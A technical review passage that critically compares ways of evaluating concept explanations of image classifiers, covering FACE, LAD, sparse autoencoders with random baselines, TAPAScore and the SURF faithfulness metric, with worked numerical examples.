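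The first complaint is less serious at the final linear layer. The network averages and takes a weighted sum there, and the reader can reproduce the result by adding up the contribution column. The complaint is serious at an earlier layer, because the rest of the network may then contain dozens of non-linear layers that nobody can compute in their head.

Whether the second complaint applies depends on which importance scores the reader sees. ICE's own weights follow from the directions and the class weights, so computing them adds no further error. But people often present the same kind of concepts with TCAV scores or Sobol indices instead. ICE's measures don't test those numbers, and neither does ConceptSHAP's completeness score. Attribution error, as Kůr and colleagues define it, fixes this for a single logit because it scores the sum of the contributions shown to the reader.

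The third complaint is still valid, because a developer who wants to know why a network confuses police vans with ambulances also needs the ambulance logit to be right.

### FACE: adding the prediction to the objective

NMF chooses its directions without any reference to the output. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argue that it can therefore spend its concepts on variation that the classifier ignores. FACE adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

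minimise ½ |A − U Vᵀ|² + λ × KL(p, q)

Here p is the model's list of class probabilities for the real embedding, q is the list for the rebuilt one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p_i ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two lists are identical. For example, if there are two classes and the model gives one of them a probability of 90% with the real embedding and 60% with the rebuilt one, KL is about 0.23.

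A low reconstruction error limits how much the logits can change, because the final layer amplifies the error by at most L, which can be computed from that layer's weights. Bhusal and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that a low error gives no control over predictions because large class weights can amplify it. But the bound is loose and softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so penalising the change in probabilities directly is still sensible. That penalty also comes with a guarantee, since by Pinsker's inequality the sum of |p_i − q_i| over all classes is at most √(2 KL).

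They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on correctly classified images, using 25 concepts per class. C-Ins and C-Del are insertion and deletion tests inside the network, scored by accuracy, and higher is better for both. C-Gini measures how concentrated the importances are: it is 0 if all concepts matter equally and close to 1 if one concept has everything. These are the results for ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50:

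| Method | Reconstruction error | KL | C-Ins | C-Del | C-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |

FACE has the worst reconstruction but the best score on every other measure. Its lead over CRAFT in KL is small here but larger elsewhere, such as 0.021 against 0.110 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces sorted into four classes. FACE also kept the predicted class on every image, while CRAFT kept it on only 40% of the train photographs from the COCO image collection.

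Whether the KL penalty deserves the credit is less clear. In an appendix, Bhusal and colleagues vary λ on ImageNet. KL is 0.302 at every setting from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁵ is the strength they use for ImageNet in their other ablations. A penalty of 10⁻²⁵ is no penalty at all, so by this measure 10⁻⁵ did nothing either. (The main results give 0.220 for what looks like the same set-up.)

Stronger penalties made KL worse, raising it from 0.420 at λ = 0.1 to 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. The optimiser must have stopped short of the minimum, because a stronger penalty can't increase KL at a true minimum. Suppose the best solution at a weak penalty λ₁ has reconstruction term R₁ and divergence K₁, and the best at a stronger penalty λ₂ has R₂ and K₂. Then R₁ + λ₁K₁ ≤ R₂ + λ₁K₂ and R₂ + λ₂K₂ ≤ R₁ + λ₂K₁. Adding the two gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(K₂ − K₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ > λ₁, K₂ can't exceed K₁. Bhusal and colleagues attribute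 the problem to the difficulty of matching a thousand probabilities at once. A penalty of 10⁵ worked well on the four classes of CelebA.

However, replacing the KL term with the squared error of the logits raised KL from 0.220 to 0.315 and lowered C-Del from 0.891 to 0.824, so the choice of penalty mattered in those runs. This is hard to reconcile with the flat results from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵.

The starting point mattered much more. FACE starts from a non-negative version of the singular value decomposition. For the class "golf", starting from random numbers instead lowered C-Del from 0.92 to 0.39 and raised KL from 0.09 to 1.49. That drop in C-Del is larger than the gap between ICE and FACE on ImageNet, although it comes from a single class.

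The reconstruction changes the class probabilities even where it never changes the predicted class. At the λ used for ImageNet, the average sum of |p_i − q_i| was 0.532, below Pinsker's limit of 0.777. Half of that sum, about 27%, is the average share of probability that the reconstruction moves to different classes.

Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept is hair and FACE's is facial features, and they conclude that the model actually relies on the face. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends on how reliable the scores are.

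### Fixing the names before finding the directions

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) changes the factorisation differently. Its method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), names each concept before finding its direction.

1. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.
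2. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, finds where each phrase applies. LAD draws a small red circle at one grid position, scores the marked image against the phrase, and repeats this for every position.
3. LAD uses these scores as the matrix U and never changes them. It only looks for the non-negative directions V that best rebuild the classifier's vectors from them.
4. For a new image it works as ICE does, keeping V fixed and searching for the best scores.

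The objective contains no term for the output. Finding V with U fixed is also much easier than NMF. Once CLIP has scored the images, LAD takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 2.6 for FACE.

The fourth step weakens the link between a concept and its name. CLIP isn't used to score a new image, so the score for "maple neck" is however much of that direction helps to rebuild the vectors. Akash and colleagues see this as a strength, because which concepts survive depends on the classifier's own geometry. In their examples, "maple neck" repeatedly marks the necks of guitars, but they don't measure how often names and regions agree. The percentages LAD displays are also shares of the reconstruction, not of the logit, so a large background concept could get a high percentage without affecting the answer.

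On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, the results were:

| Method | Top-1 agreement | C-Ins | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |

When Akash and colleagues let the method learn U as well, which turns it back into ordinary NMF, top-1 agreement stayed at 1.000 but C-Del fell to 0.507. They conclude that the language anchor helps the method find directions that matter for the classifier's predictions.

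LAD did not work on a vision transformer. Top-1 agreement and C-Ins were both 0.98, but C-Del was 0.02 and the concept maps spread over the background. This transformer reads its answer from a separate summary vector, which the test carried over unchanged from the original run. Akash and colleagues give that as a reason for the low C-Del. It undermines the two high scores just as much, because the network could get the answer from the summary vector whatever the concepts contained. This is a clear example of Kumar and Ahuja's complaint that the original network can be responsible for the result.

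### One average concept would beat them all

Top-1 agreement close to 1 is weak evidence of faithfulness when the concepts come from a single class. For example, if the only concept is the average embedding of the correctly classified photographs of police vans, every photograph has the same reconstruction, but top-1 agreement is still exactly 1. This is because the final layer is linear, so the logits of the average embedding are the averages of the photographs' logits. "Police van" has the highest logit for every photograph, so it also has the highest average.

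This explanation also gets the highest possible scores on the other tests if we add 24 unused concepts to bring the total to 25. Inserting the first concept restores every prediction, so C-Ins is 24.5/25 = 0.98 under the formula in *FACE*. Deleting it leaves an embedding of zeros, which the network will almost always assign to some other class, so C-Del is 25/26, or 0.962. C-Gini is 24/25 = 0.96. No method in the two tables reaches any of these values.

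FACE comes close to this degenerate case. On COCO with a ResNet-34, its C-Gini was 0.947, which with 25 concepts requires the top concept to have at least 84% of the total importance on average. FACE measures importance with Sobol indices, which square the contributions, so the top concept's lead in the logit may be only a little over two to one. A likely cause is FACE's initial decomposition, whose first direction is the single non-negative direction that best fits all the embeddings of the class and is usually close to their average.

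LAD's scores also look different next to the maximum. Akash and colleagues report that faithfulness improves as the number of concepts grows, but the highest possible scores grow too, assuming they use the same formulas as *FACE*:

| Concepts | C-Ins | Highest possible | C-Del | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
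| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 |

Most of the improvement in C-Ins is the maximum moving up.

The experiment without the language anchor can also be read another way. By the formulas, a C-Del of 0.902 means that predictions stayed the same through between one and two deletions on average, and 0.507 means that they stayed the same through about twelve. Ordinary NMF may have found directions that matter less to the classifier, as Akash and colleagues say, or it may have spread the evidence over many concepts, so that deleting a few did not change the prediction. If the network recognises a cat by its ears, whiskers and fur together, the explanation with the lower score could be the more faithful one.

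On photographs of the retina, LAD had a C-Del of 0.954, the best of the four methods, and all four had a C-Ins of 0.980. This means the top concept alone restores the diagnosis, and removing it leaves at most about 20% of the predictions correct. Akash and colleagues call LAD's concepts the most causally decisive of any method and suggest that signs of disease are confined to small regions. Even if a doctor sees several named signs listed for one eye, the prediction depends almost entirely on one of them, by this test.

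On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's C-Del was only 0.418, though this was still the best of the three methods tested. LAD's concepts mostly lay along the edge of the lesion, and Akash and colleagues reason that deleting them left the evidence inside the lesion intact. But the test runs on the rebuilt embedding, which contains only concepts, so any evidence that survived must have been in the concepts not yet deleted.

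A low KL is harder to get with an average embedding, because it gives every photograph the same probabilities, while the model is more confident about some police vans than others. Akash and colleagues don't report KL or any error on the logits, so we can't tell from their results whether LAD reproduces those differences.

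## Sparse autoencoders for vision: comparing learned concepts with random ones

One average concept can beat ICE, FACE and LAD only because each of their explanations covers a single class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds one set of concepts for all classes, so no single concept can produce the right answer for every image. But an SAE usually has thousands of concepts, and a few of them will match almost any pattern by chance. Its scores are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them with those of an SAE whose concepts are random. Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly for language models. There is less evidence for vision, and the results are not identical to those for language.

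### From embedding to concepts and back

An SAE computes concept scores for an embedding h and rebuilds h from them in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights and adds constants, which gives one number per concept.
2. The Top-K step keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result is the list of concept scores, z.
3. The decoder multiplies each concept direction by its score and adds up the results: ĥ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + b, where b is a learned constant vector.

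Training adjusts the weights to make the loss |h − ĥ|² small on average. SAEs without a Top-K step set only the negative numbers to zero, and they add λ × (z_1 + z_2 + …) to the loss, which pushes small scores towards zero.

Suppose K is 2 and the encoder gives four concepts the values 3, −1, 0.5 and 2. The Top-K step keeps the 3 and the 2. If those two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and b is zero, the reconstruction is (3, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.2, 1.6). If the embedding was (4, 2), the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2.

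The number of concepts, or dictionary size, is usually larger than the number of dimensions in the embedding. *Archetypal SAE* mostly uses five times as many concepts as dimensions, or 3,840 concepts for DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The reasoning is that a network can represent more patterns than it has dimensions, as long as few of them occur at once. Without the limit on active concepts, a dictionary this large could rebuild every embedding exactly even if its directions were random.

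SAEs also scale well because they train in small batches and compute a new image's scores in one step, without the search that NMF requires. For DINOv2, each pass through ImageNet provided over 250 million patch embeddings for training.

### Different runs, different concepts

Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE on the same data four times, changing only the random seed, and got noticeably different concepts. To measure the difference, they matched the concepts of two runs one to one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for a Top-K SAE with 2,000 concepts and 0.93 for a variant of NMF that allows negative directions.

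They interpret 0.54 as meaning that roughly half of the concepts survive a new run and half are new. But the average would be the same if every concept had a moderately similar partner in the other run, so the average alone isn't enough to tell which happened. For the second most important "rabbit" concept, the closest match in another run had a similarity of 0.58. Two sets of random directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1, so the runs are more similar than chance would explain. But someone who reads the explanation from one run can't tell which of its concepts another run would have found.

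Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every concept direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings:

D = W C

The rows of D are the concept directions, and the rows of C are 32,000 K-means cluster centres of the data. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction, and a parameter δ limits the size of that correction. The relaxed version scored 0.927 on stability and explained 89.3% of the variance of the embeddings, against 89.5% for the ordinary Top-K SAE, so it gained stability with almost no loss in reconstruction.

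Some of that stability may come from how the concepts are initialised. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts as one of the cluster centres, so two runs that share their centres begin with identical concepts, whereas runs of an ordinary SAE begin with different random ones. Stability is also not evidence of faithfulness, because a method could return the same irrelevant concepts every time.

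Fel and colleagues' plausibility score does involve the model's own weights. For each class, it takes the weight vector w_i from the final linear layer and finds the concept direction most similar to it:

plausibility = average over classes i of max over concepts k of (w_i · d_k)

with all vectors scaled to length one. On a ResNet-50, the Top-K SAE scored 0.23 with 512 concepts and 0.31 with 32,000. The relaxed archetypal SAE scored about 0.62 at both sizes. By a rough calculation, 32,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.09, so both kinds of SAE do better than chance. However, the weight vectors themselves would get a perfect 1, although as concepts they tell a reader nothing. Archetypal directions may also have a built-in advantage, since the average embedding of a class tends to point in a similar direction to its weights.

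In another test, they knew which objects each image contained. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained an SAE on the embeddings with one concept per object. For each object, they chose the concept and threshold that best predicted its presence. On ResNet-50 embeddings, archetypal SAEs reached 96% accuracy, Top-K SAEs 82% and K-means 76%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20, so K-means did little better than this baseline.

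### What a good reconstruction establishes

A low reconstruction error shows that the scores and directions together retain most of the embedding, but not that the network uses the individual directions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) sets out the theory behind this. Different sets of concepts can account for exactly the same embeddings, so the embeddings can't determine which set is right without further assumptions.

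Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each embedding from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active concepts. When all directions were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, a Top-K SAE, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-K found only 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

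In language models, too, an SAE can reconstruct well with far less training data than it needs to learn stable concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the concepts had a close match in that SAE, compared with 29% when training used 50 million tokens.

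Downstream loss applies ICE's test to an SAE by measuring how much worse the model's predictions get when the rest of the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use it to prove bounds on a language model's loss. They state that it tests whether the reconstruction as a whole preserves the model's predictions, and they don't address whether any single concept is meaningful or has a causal role.

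### Random parts in SAEs for language models

To find out how much of an SAE's performance depends on learned concepts, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. All scores in this experiment are for language models.

- A frozen decoder has random concept directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point.
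- A frozen encoder has random weights for detecting concepts, and only the threshold and the directions are learned.

Each variant was trained on 500 million tokens, using embeddings from the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Every SAE had 73,728 concepts, with about 160 active at a time. Probing picks the one concept whose score best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a simple classifier on it. A second version uses five concepts. Causal editing copies concept scores from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and a trained mask chooses which scores to copy. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

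| Variant | Explained variance | Probing, one concept | Probing, five concepts | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Freezing the decoder halved explained variance but lowered the score for probing with one concept only from 0.721 to 0.669. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe what each concept responds to and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on this test and the soft-frozen one 0.88. They conclude that the standard measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

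That conclusion seems right, but the stronger claim that random SAEs match trained ones needs qualifying. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the SAE with a frozen decoder keeps about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, not 93%. Probing also uses only the concept scores, which the encoder produces, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant comparison, and it keeps about 62% of the advantage.

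Causal editing has a similar floor. Its score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing would fail completely on the first part and succeed on the second, for a score of about 0.5. The frozen decoder keeps only about 28% of the trained SAE's advantage over that floor. Korznikov and colleagues also report results for a later layer of Gemma and for Llama-3-8B, where the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The frozen variants came close to those scores, but the trained SAEs made hardly any successful edits in these cases.

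The soft-frozen decoder is the only variant that matches the trained SAE on editing, but training can still change its random directions considerably. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given pattern, so training could bring it to a cosine of about 0.6 with that pattern. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.3. Under that limit, editing scored 0.681 and probing 0.637, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' case more strongly than the results at 0.8.

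Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were reliably better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of the 60 comparisons on single-concept probing and editing. Three runs per variant are too few to conclude from the other 19 that the variants perform equally. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the frozen variants alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

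They also found that after 5% of the training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, against 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If SAEs for vision behave the same way, this may explain why runs with different seeds end up with different concepts, since they start from different random directions.

### The same comparison on images

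Korznikov and colleagues' evidence on vision is much more limited. They took existing SAEs for four layers of CLIP, the image-and-text network that LAD uses, and compared them with SAEs of the same design whose weights were all random. For concepts that were active on fewer than 0.1% of images, they showed ImageNet photographs at four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. In the third and ninth layers, some trained concepts were clearly more coherent than the random ones. In the fifth and seventh layers, many trained concepts were ambiguous, so the difference was not always clear.

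The comparison included no scores or independent judges, so it doesn't establish how often trained concepts look better than random ones. Showing weaker activations is still a good idea, because a concept looks most coherent in its highest-scoring patches.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of photographs that people had already labelled: birds with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and everyday scenes from COCO with 80 kinds of object. They treat each SAE concept as on or off for an image, and for each label they find the concept that agrees with it best. They measure agreement with the F1 score, which is high only if the concept is on for most images with the label and for few without it.

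An SAE may split one label among several concepts. The matching procedure therefore starts with the concept that best fits the label and removes the images it accounts for. It then picks the concept that best fits the remaining images, and stops after three concepts or when adding another no longer helps. The combined match counts as "on" if any of its concepts is on. Combining concepts this way worked better than using a single one.

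A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a concept that matches a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs matched the labels better as the number of concepts grew from 128 to 4,096. They therefore compared dictionary sizes by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score. All the trained SAEs scored well below a classifier trained for each label directly on the embeddings, so the embeddings contained information about the labels that the concepts didn't isolate.

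### Changing one attribute at a time

A concept can match a label without responding to the thing the label describes. One concept that matched "sports ball" had four strongest images that all came from tennis, one of which contained no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a bird has one attribute changed, such as a plain breast that becomes spotted. In 2,534 others, an object disappears from a scene. Their score for these pairs, TAPAScore, is

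TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change, after the edit, in whether the concepts matched to the added attribute are on, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose the "spotted" concepts switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 10%, so that Δ_add is 0.3. If the "plain" concepts switch off in 35% and on in 15%, Δ_rem is −0.2 and the score is 0.5. For the scenes, where objects are only removed, Δ_add is zero.

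Klotz and colleagues then checked which measures could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. Their matching score fell clearly for both, and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse:

- The monosemanticity score, which checks whether the images that activate a concept resemble one another, hardly changed.
- A score based on predicting labels from concepts failed on birds but worked on scenes.
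- A score for whether similar images keep similar concept scores was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The last result is less strange than it sounds, because random directions tend to preserve distances between embeddings.

These results are more encouraging than those for language models, but the baselines differ. Klotz and colleagues' measures distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones, which have learned nothing. The language-model baselines are a harder test because only the decoder or encoder is frozen, and the rest is trained on millions of examples. Klotz and colleagues' measures might also pass this test, but checking would require training SAEs with frozen decoders or encoders on images.

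The two measures also sometimes conflict. For Top-K SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 concepts, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, SAEs that matched the labels better did not generally respond better to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, though the decline at large sizes was milder with DINOv2.

The edits are imperfect. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had not flagged. Concepts matched to untouched attributes switched on or off 21% of the time on the bird pairs, compared with 12% on the scenes. The 21% rate is high for attributes that weren't supposed to change, though Klotz and colleagues call it low. Some of it may be due to unintended changes by the image generator rather than to the SAE.

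### Reconstruction and rediscovery

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether several methods find objects that people have labelled. They learned concepts, without labels, from ImageNet embeddings produced by DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They then looked for the single concept that best detects each kind of object in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects.

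In the results below, reconstruction error is the share of the variance that the method leaves unexplained. Purity is the share of a concept's 16 highest-scoring patches that belong to the right class. A class counts as recovered if its best concept has an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means every patch of that class scores higher on the concept than all other patches. Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the directions.

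| Method | Reconstruction error | Active concepts per patch | Purity | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.298 | 256 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| SAE | 0.166 | 379 | 0.748 | 26.4% |

Beattie and colleagues call the reconstructions comparable once sparsity is taken into account, yet the SAE recovered more than three times as many classes as PCA. The SAE did have a lower error and more active concepts, so this comparison doesn't fully separate reconstruction quality from class recovery. Another of their SAEs, a Matryoshka SAE, separates the two better. It trains nested dictionaries so that the first few concepts have to give a rough reconstruction on their own. With only 6.5 active concepts per patch, its error was 0.591, worse than that of K-means, but it recovered 40.5% of the classes.

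K-means had the highest purity of the four methods in the table but recovered the fewest classes. Its best cluster for "person" responded to roads. Purity depends only on the top 16 patches, so a concept can have high purity if it detects one narrow kind of example, even if it misses all the others.

Part of the SAE's lead over PCA may be luck, because the SAE had 16,384 concepts to choose from and PCA had 256. Klotz and colleagues showed that a bigger pool helps even without training. But K-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so pool size can't be the whole explanation. A comparison with an untrained SAE would have shown how much pool size contributed.

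### Why finding a concept doesn't show that the model uses it

An embedding can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Suppose the embedding is (2, 5), where the second number indicates how much the scene looks indoor, and the weights of the two classes are (3, 0) and (1, 0). The logits are 6 and 2. An SAE could learn the direction (0, 1) as a concept whose score matches the label "indoors" perfectly and changes correctly whenever someone edits the photograph. But setting that score to zero leaves the logits at 6 and 2.

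Matching and rediscovery compare concept scores with labels. TAPAScore goes further by testing whether a change in the image changes the concept score, but not whether the concept score affects an output. Testing that requires a measure based on the output, such as SURF. These experiments often had no classification to explain, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce embeddings with many possible uses. The same "indoors" concept could be essential to one classifier built on these embeddings and irrelevant to another.

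Matching concepts to labels can also underrate an SAE, because a network may rely on patterns that nobody has labelled. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE found a DINOv2 concept for the shadows of dogs and another that responds to barbers but not to their customers. A test based on a fixed list of objects would miss both. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched concepts may capture backgrounds or low-level patterns that the network uses. Recovering labelled concepts is therefore mainly evidence about interpretability, since it shows that some concepts correspond to things people have names for.

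### Scoring several properties separately

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) does not combine such different properties into one ranking. It evaluates bottleneck models, including five that discover their own concepts, three of them with SAEs. For these five, one score measures whether a concept highlights similar regions in different images. Other scores measure whether a concept mixes several meanings and whether a few concepts provide most of the evidence for the prediction. The three SAE-based models also get a score for how distinct their concept directions are.

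The results varied widely between properties. The regions a concept highlighted were often dissimilar, even in models that did well on the other scores. Two measures of whether a concept mixes several meanings gave nearly opposite results for two of the SAE-based models. One relies on a language model's descriptions of the image regions, and the other, which Alshami and colleagues designed, groups the regions by visual similarity. Both measures correlated with people's judgments in a user study, the visual one more strongly.

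All three SAE-based models scored high on having distinct directions, but a random dictionary in 512 dimensions would also score about 0.98. The score is one minus the average positive cosine between directions, and random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

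## A linear test of faithfulness, and how it fares on random explanations

A concept can match people's labels and respond correctly to edited photographs without affecting the classifier's answer, so a test of faithfulness has to relate the explanation to the classifier's output. Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) does this. Kumar and Ahuja multiply each concept's score by its importance, add up the results for each class, and measure how far the totals are from the model's outputs. They do this without deleting anything or training anything to connect the concepts to the output.

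They base the design on three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is complicated, the reader still can't see how the model reached its answer.
- The surrogate should use every part of the explanation. If a test ignores the importances, wrong importances can't hurt the score.
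- The error should cover all the outputs, so that an explanation can't do well by matching the top class and getting the rest wrong.

### Copying the form of the final layer

SURF borrows its form from the zero-error explanation, whose directions and importances come from the final linear layer's own weights. Without the constant, the logit of class i is

w_i · h = |w_i| × (v_i · h), where v_i = w_i / |w_i|

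The concept score is v_i · h and the importance is |w_i|. SURF replaces them with the scores and importances of the method under test:

ŷ_i = α_i1 u_i1 + α_i2 u_i2 + … + α_iK u_iK

Here u_ik is the score of class i's k-th concept and α_ik is its importance. If the network doesn't average over grid positions, the sum runs over positions as well.

The formula doesn't reconstruct h, so concepts can omit most of the embedding and still have zero error, as long as the omitted part doesn't affect the logits. Kumar and Ahuja count this as an advantage over tests based on reconstruction. It is an advantage over measuring reconstruction error, but not over ICE's test, which also compares outputs.

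The two tests are closely related at the final layer. There, ICE's rebuilt logit equals the SURF sum with each importance set to w_i · v_ik, where v_ik is the concept's direction. ICE's test therefore scores the concepts using the right importances for their directions, while SURF uses the importances given to the reader.

Those importances must be in logit points per unit of concept score. A TCAV score is a share of images and a Sobol index is a share of variance, so neither measures how many points a concept adds. An explanation can rank its concepts perfectly with such numbers and still have a large SURF error. By Kumar and Ahuja's reasoning, the explanation deserves this penalty, because anyone who multiplied the importances by the concept scores and added the results would get the wrong total. The penalty seems harsh if the method's designers only meant to provide a ranking.

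SURF also works only at the final layer. The path from an earlier layer to the output is non-linear, so we have no reason to expect a weighted sum of concept scores to match the output. Kumar and Ahuja leave this case to future work, so SURF can't evaluate CRAFT's sub-concepts, or ACE's concepts at the layer where ACE finds them.

### One error for logits and one for probabilities

SURF reports two distances. With y for the model's logits, p for its probabilities, and hats for the surrogate's versions, they are

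SURF-MAE = average over images and classes of |y_i − ŷ_i|

SURF-EMD = average over images of ½ × (|p_1 − p̂_1| + |p_2 − p̂_2| + …)

MAE stands for mean absolute error, and EMD for earth mover's distance. Here the EMD is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one list into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a person's age, Kumar and Ahuja use only the MAE.

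Logit errors are hard to interpret because logit ranges vary a lot between networks. Averaging over classes also dilutes the error on the class that matters most. With 101 classes, an error of 10 on the predicted class's logit adds only about 0.1 to the average. With probabilities, errors on the other classes barely count, because softmax gives nearly all the probability to the leading class. If a model's logits are 10, 2 and 0 and the surrogate's are 10, 0 and 2, the EMD is about 0.0003, even though the surrogate ranks the wrong class second.

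A constant shift in the logits also affects the MAE but not the EMD. In an earlier version of the paper, Kumar and Ahuja applied the constant shift that best aligned the two sets of logits before measuring the distance between them. The formula in the final version has no such correction.

### A small example

Suppose the embedding is (2, 1) and the three classes have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), with no constants. The model's logits are then 2, 1 and −1. The explanation below has the right direction for each class but the wrong importances.

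| Class | Direction | Score | True importance | Model's logit | Importance shown | Surrogate's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 1.41 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.14 |

The surrogate ranks the classes in the same order as the model, so top-1 agreement is perfect. But its three logits are off by 1, 0.9 and 0.86, which gives an MAE of 0.92. The model's probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, and the surrogate's are 57.9%, 23.6% and 18.5%. The surrogate shifts about 15 percentage points of probability to the third class, so the EMD is 0.15.

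ICE's test gives zero error for the same explanation. It rebuilds the embedding separately for each class from that class's own concept. For class 3 this gives −0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, −0.5), which is very different from the original embedding, (2, 1). Yet applying the class weights gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, the correct logit. The other two logits are also correct, because each concept's direction is parallel to its class's weights. The test doesn't use the importances, so they could be any numbers without changing the error.

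If the importances shown are changed to 1.5, 2 and 0, the surrogate's logits become 3, 2 and 0, each exactly one point too high. The MAE is 1, slightly worse than before, but the EMD is 0. The first explanation is therefore more faithful by SURF's logit error (MAE), while the second is more faithful by its probability error (EMD).

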